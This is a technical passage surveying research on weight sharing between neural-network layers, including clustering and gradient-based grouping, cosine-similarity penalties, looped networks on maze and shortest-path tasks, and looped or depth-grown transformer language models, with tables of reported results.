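In the trial run, layers of all sizes share the same templates, so the method has to resize the templates by interpolation, as you would resize a photo. In WRN 28-10, the pool has about 3.7 million numbers. Splitting it into four templates would give each one 921,600, exactly enough for a typical layer in stage 2. The method would have to shrink the templates for stage 1 and stretch them for stage 3.

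One version of the method clusters the coefficient vectors. Another learns an embedding of 24 numbers for each layer, computes the layer's coefficients from it with a shared linear formula, and clusters the embeddings.

Ordinary k-means uses the straight-line distance between vectors, so its groups may not match the layer similarity matrix. For example, the coefficient vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 5 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96 but are only 1.4 apart. K-means is therefore more likely to group the second pair. Grouping layers by cosine similarity requires scaling the vectors to length 1 before clustering and treating a vector and its negative as equivalent.

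Plummer and colleagues compared several ways of forming groups, always keeping the number of parameters the same as in the ordinary network. They used WRN 28-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and WRN 50-2 for ImageNet.

| Groups | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | ImageNet top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 3.57% | 19.44% | 5.84% |
| One group for the whole network | 3.71% | 19.99% | 6.18% |
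| Random | 3.63% | 20.36% | 5.91% |
| Manual | 3.38% | 19.29% | 5.82% |
| Clustered coefficients | 3.51% | 19.47% | 5.86% |
| Clustered embeddings | 3.42% | 19.24% | 5.96% |

On CIFAR-100, the best automatic groups beat random ones by 1.1 points, so it matters which layers share. But they beat manual groups by only 0.05 points, far less than the variation between runs (about 0.3 points). Clustering the coefficients, the closest equivalent of using the LSM, did no better there than not sharing. The main advantage of automatic grouping is that it works for networks in which few layers have the same shape.

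Shapeshifter also allows much smaller networks. With a quarter of the original parameters, a Shapeshifter version of WRN 28-10 had an error of 20.11% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.48% for the soft-shared version with a third. But small networks need fewer groups. With 4 million parameters, the error was 21.31% with four groups and 24.99% with 16, because some of the 16 groups had too few parameters to fill their layers without repeating some.

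### Which layers ended up together

For WRN 28-10, the manual scheme has 14 groups: three groups of six layers and 11 layers on their own. The automatic scheme also had 14 groups, including 10 or 11 with a single layer, but these single layers came late in the network, while the early layers shared the other three or four groups. Plummer and colleagues saw this pattern with different random seeds and concluded that sharing is harder in the last layers.

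This seems to conflict with the view of Jastrzębski and colleagues that later blocks refine features and should therefore repeat more. But the conflict may not be real. The trial run stretches the templates most for the largest layers, which are the last ones, and this may be part of why their coefficients differ from the rest.

Plummer and colleagues also found that different layers often converged to similar coefficients, which supports Savarese and Maire's central observation. They consider this a drawback because it ends up "limiting sharing". A group with four templates can produce four independent weight tensors, but if all its layers learn the same mixture, it produces only one. This wastes part of a fixed parameter budget, although similar coefficients are desirable when looking for loops.

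### Similar weights with opposed gradients

Teterwak, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compose SuperWeights for Neural Parameter Allocation Search*, object that comparing layers' parameters overlooks conflicts between the layers. For example, two layers that share weights have identical parameters, but if the gradient is (2, −1) for one and (−2, 1) for the other, the gradients add up to zero and the shared weights don't change. Each layer could lower the error if it had its own weights.

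They therefore compare gradients instead:

1. Make all layers share weights wherever their sizes allow, and train for a few epochs.
2. Add up each layer's gradient for the shared weights over an epoch, and compute the cosine similarity for every pair of layers.
3. Go through the pairs from most to least similar. As long as the cosine is above 0.1, put the two layers in the same group, merging existing groups if necessary.
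4. Leave every remaining layer on its own, and restart training with these groups.
5. After 10 epochs of hard sharing within each group, compare the gradients of the shared coefficients in the same way. Layers that don't match well enough get their own coefficients and continue with soft sharing.

To avoid stretching templates, the method builds large layers by joining smaller blocks of weights, some of which smaller layers also use.

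The merging rule has the same weakness as tying layers by a similarity threshold, because two layers can both match a third without matching each other. With a threshold as low as 0.1, a group can contain two layers whose gradients are almost opposite (a cosine of about −0.98).

The test only makes sense early in training, because once training has converged, the gradients of all the layers that share a tensor must add up to about zero, apart from the effect of weight decay. If two layers share the tensor, their gradients then either vanish or point in opposite directions. The test also measures whether layers would benefit from separate weights, not whether they currently do the same thing.

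Teterwak and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the same two networks, with three runs each.

| Dataset | Share of original parameters | Accuracy without gradient comparison | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 94.80% | 94.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 95.84% | 95.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 74.99% | 75.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 78.57% | 78.94% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 68.24% | 68.42% |
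| ImageNet | 10% | 70.79% | 71.14% |

The gains are real but small, at most two or three times the variation between runs. The paper's text reports a half-point gain on ImageNet, but its table shows gains of 0.18 and 0.35 points.

Comparing gradients helped more when three networks of different widths shared parameters. On CIFAR-100, each network was 2.0 to 2.8 points more accurate than when the groups came from clustering coefficients. Their combined accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 80.7% for clustering coefficients and 81.4% for grouping layers by depth. In another experiment with four equal-sized networks, the gradient method improved accuracy by 0.9 points when the networks had 7 million parameters between them, but not when they had 36.5 million, because conflicts between layers matter less when there are enough parameters.

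In a pair of networks with different depths, the gradient method tended to put neighbouring layers in different groups. This fits the chessboard pattern in the LSM.

### A penalty for being different

The second use of layer similarity is to push layers towards repetition. Savarese and Maire do this by subtracting the sum of all the entries in the LSM from the training loss:

new loss = L − λ Σᵢⱼ S(i, j)

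where L is the original loss and λ sets the strength of the push. Since training minimises the loss, it now also favours high similarity. In the extreme case, every entry reaches 1 and the whole group becomes one layer that runs repeatedly.

To see how the penalty acts on a pair of layers, let uᵢ and uⱼ be their coefficient vectors scaled to length 1, with a positive cosine c. The term for this pair changes fastest if α(i) moves in the direction

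(uⱼ − c uᵢ) / ‖α(i)‖

This turns layer i's vector towards layer j's without changing its length. The push has size √(1 − c²)/‖α(i)‖, so it weakens as the layers align. At a cosine of 0.98, it is a fifth as strong as for nearly perpendicular vectors. If c is negative, the push is towards −uⱼ, because the LSM ignores the sign of c.

The penalty acts on the coefficients, not the weights, and similar coefficients don't guarantee similar weights when the templates differ in length. A network could therefore avoid most of the penalty while its layers stay different. Applying the penalty to the cosine similarity of the weights would prevent this.

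If a network was trained with a penalty, high similarity in its matrix may be due only to a large λ, so it is not evidence that the task favours repetition.

### Finding shortest paths

Savarese and Maire tested the penalty on a task that seems well suited to loops. Each example is a 32 × 32 grid with two marked points, and each square has a 0.1 probability of containing an obstacle. The network has to mark the squares on a shortest path between the points, where paths can only move horizontally and vertically.

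One way to solve this is to spread outwards from both points, one square at a time, and record how many steps it takes to reach each square. A square lies on a shortest path if its distances from the two points add up to the distance between them. Most of the computation repeats the same step, which only needs a square and its immediate neighbours, the area a 3 × 3 convolution covers.

Each network begins with a 1 × 1 convolution that turns two input channels into 32. Twenty 3 × 3 convolutions follow, each with batch normalisation, a ReLU and its own shortcut. A final 1 × 1 convolution produces the output.

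Training had five phases of 50 epochs, each with 5,000 examples. In the first phase, the second point lay within a 5 × 5 area around the first point. The area grew to 9 × 9, 13 × 13, 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 in the later phases. Without detours, the longest path therefore grew from 4 steps to 20.

Few squares lie on a path, so a network that marked nothing would be right about almost every square. Savarese and Maire therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked squares that are correct) and recall (the share of correct squares that the network marks):

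F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They compared three networks:

| Network | First phase | Later phases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | slower than the penalised network | adapted more slowly than the soft-sharing network and scored lower |
| Soft sharing, one template per layer | slower than the penalised network | adapted fastest and scored highest |
| Soft sharing with the penalty, λ = 0.01 | learned fastest | adapted badly to harder examples |

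The results are available only as curves, not as numbers. The soft-sharing network had the same capacity as the ordinary one, so its advantage must come from how it trained. Each network also trained on the harder examples, so the experiment mainly shows how quickly the networks adapted, although Savarese and Maire describe the advantage as better extrapolation.

In the penalised network, all the similarities quickly reached 1, which left it with one convolution repeated 20 times. Even with a λ of 0.01, the penalty could easily outweigh the task loss, L. The 20 layers have 380 similarities off the diagonal, so making all the layers identical lowers the total loss by up to 3.8. If L was the usual cross-entropy averaged over squares, guessing at random would give an L of only 0.69.

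A single repeated layer may also not be enough for this task, which involves both spreading outwards and comparing distances. Savarese and Maire's 100-layer network for the same task developed two large sets of similar layers. They don't report results for smaller values of λ, so it is unclear whether encouraging similarity less strongly would have helped.

### Loops that match ordinary networks

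Repeating layers doesn't by itself prevent a network from solving such tasks. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same effective depth, which is the number of layers an input passes through, counting repeats. One network in each pair had separate weights for each middle layer, while the other ran the same layer or block several times.

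The two kinds of network performed similarly on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a looped residual network with 12 million parameters did almost exactly as well as an ordinary 15-layer one with 31 million. Where extra layers unexpectedly made an ordinary network worse, extra passes also made the looped one worse.

Looped networks with separate batch normalisation for each pass had a third as many parameters as the standard ResNet-18 and came close to its accuracy. Their accuracy was 0.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.3 points lower on a set of handwritten characters and 0.6 points higher on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 that shared weights between layers wherever their shapes allowed was 1.35 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

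Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained residual networks to solve mazes, counting a maze as solved only if the network labelled every pixel correctly. Networks with 8 to 44 layers did better the deeper they were, and looped ones did almost exactly as well as ordinary ones. One reason might be that each extra layer lets a network see more of the maze. To check this, they spread out the kernels so that even shallow networks could see further. Depth still helped just as much:

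| Effective depth | Small mazes solved, looped | Small mazes solved, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| 12 | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| 16 | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 95.0% |

These networks were less constrained than Savarese and Maire's penalised one. They repeated a block of four different convolutions, with one separate convolution before the loop and three after it. They also trained on one size of maze at a time, so they never had to adapt a loop learned on easier examples.

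Schwarzschild and colleagues also fitted simple classifiers to the features after each of four blocks in an ordinary network and each of four passes through the loop in a looped one. The classifiers' test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.6% to 90.6% in the ordinary network and from 82.3% to 90.3% in the looped one. Comparing how features improve with depth therefore can't show whether a network repeats its weights. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to other kinds of images, tasks or architectures.

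### A cosine penalty in language models

The closest later counterpart to Savarese and Maire's penalty comes from transformers. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, divided a 24-layer language model with about a billion parameters into blocks of k layers. They rewarded each layer for resembling the layer in the same position in the next block:

R = 1/(24 − k) × Σᵢ cos(W(i), W(i + k))

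They computed R separately for each type of weight matrix, averaged the results and multiplied the average by λ. This term has a plus sign in the paper, which would make the layers less similar, but the high similarities reported there show that training rewarded a high R.

With k = 2, the same formula would reward the chessboard pattern in a wide residual network. Unlike Savarese and Maire's penalty, the formula compares the weights themselves and doesn't push all layers to be the same. With k = 4, for example, the model can keep four different layers and repeat them six times.

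With λ = 10 and k = 4, the cosine similarity between the weights of successive blocks was about 0.98 or higher. In the ordinary model, it was very low for the large matrices. The ordinary layers may still have done similar things, since the comparison didn't match their hidden units. The penalty pushes the hidden units of successive blocks into the same order as well as making their weights alike.

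The table compares these models with one that strictly loops four layers. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| Penalty, k = 4, λ = 1 | 7.41 | 11.2 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 42.5 |
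| Penalty, k = 4, λ = 10 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |
| Penalty, k = 12, λ = 10 | 7.51 | 10.1 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 50.7 |
| Four layers looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The strict loop did well on simple reasoning but lost much of its ability to recall facts. With the strong penalty and k = 4, the model matched the loop on reasoning without getting worse at anything else. A cosine of 0.98 still allows a 20% difference between two layers' weights, which may be enough to store facts.

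The weaker penalty lowered the reasoning score by 5 points, while the stronger one raised it by almost 10. The weaker penalty may have been too small to help, or scores on these tasks may vary a lot between runs. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking up a value, such as finding b after reading "a=1, b=2, c=6". Accuracy on these tasks rose from about 72% to 87%, but it rose only from about 23% to 27% when the model had to follow one variable to another first.

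### When a bias towards repetition helps

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares strict loops with depth growing, a gentler way to encourage repetition, but doesn't test the cosine penalty. Depth growing starts training with a shallow network and deepens it in stages by inserting copies of its middle layers. The copies start out identical but can diverge as training continues. The figures below are for models based on a 24-layer design with 1.7 billion parameters.

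| Model | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| 12 layers looped twice | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Loop in the middle only | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Grown by copying middle layers | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |

Looping 12 layers twice improved simple reasoning but made the model worse at maths word problems than not looping. Saunshi and colleagues had found that looping helped with maths, so that benefit of strict loops isn't reliable. The grown model did best in every column. At the smaller size of 360 million parameters, growing raised the reasoning score by only 1.5 points, and another way of copying layers lowered it.

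The grown models also benefited from loops they had never trained with. When Kapl and colleagues repeated a block of four middle layers, accuracy on a word-copying task as much as doubled. One extra pass gave most of the gain, and more than two often made the results worse. Repeating the block rarely improved the ordinary model. This suggests that growing had produced a block that was useful to apply more than once, even though all the layers had separate weights.

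The experiments favour a mild bias towards repetition for tasks that involve repeating a step, provided that layers can still differ. Image classification has less to gain from this bias. When Lippl and colleagues gave residual blocks the same starting weights and coupled their gradients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell, although soft sharing without a penalty had slightly improved it in Savarese and Maire's networks. Strict repetition does the most harm where a network has to store many separate facts. It also seems to work better when limited to the middle of a network, with separate layers at each end, than when used throughout.

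Layers with the same weights can also play different roles. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines Ouro, a language model that runs 48 layers four times. The study estimates how a small change in the features at each of the 192 steps affects the final output. The estimates for two passes through the same layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.676, slightly lower than the 0.711 for all pairs of steps. For adjacent steps, it was 0.989. These estimates include the effect of everything that comes later, so they were bound to depend on position, but they show that a layer's contribution to the output can change from pass to pass while its weights stay the same.
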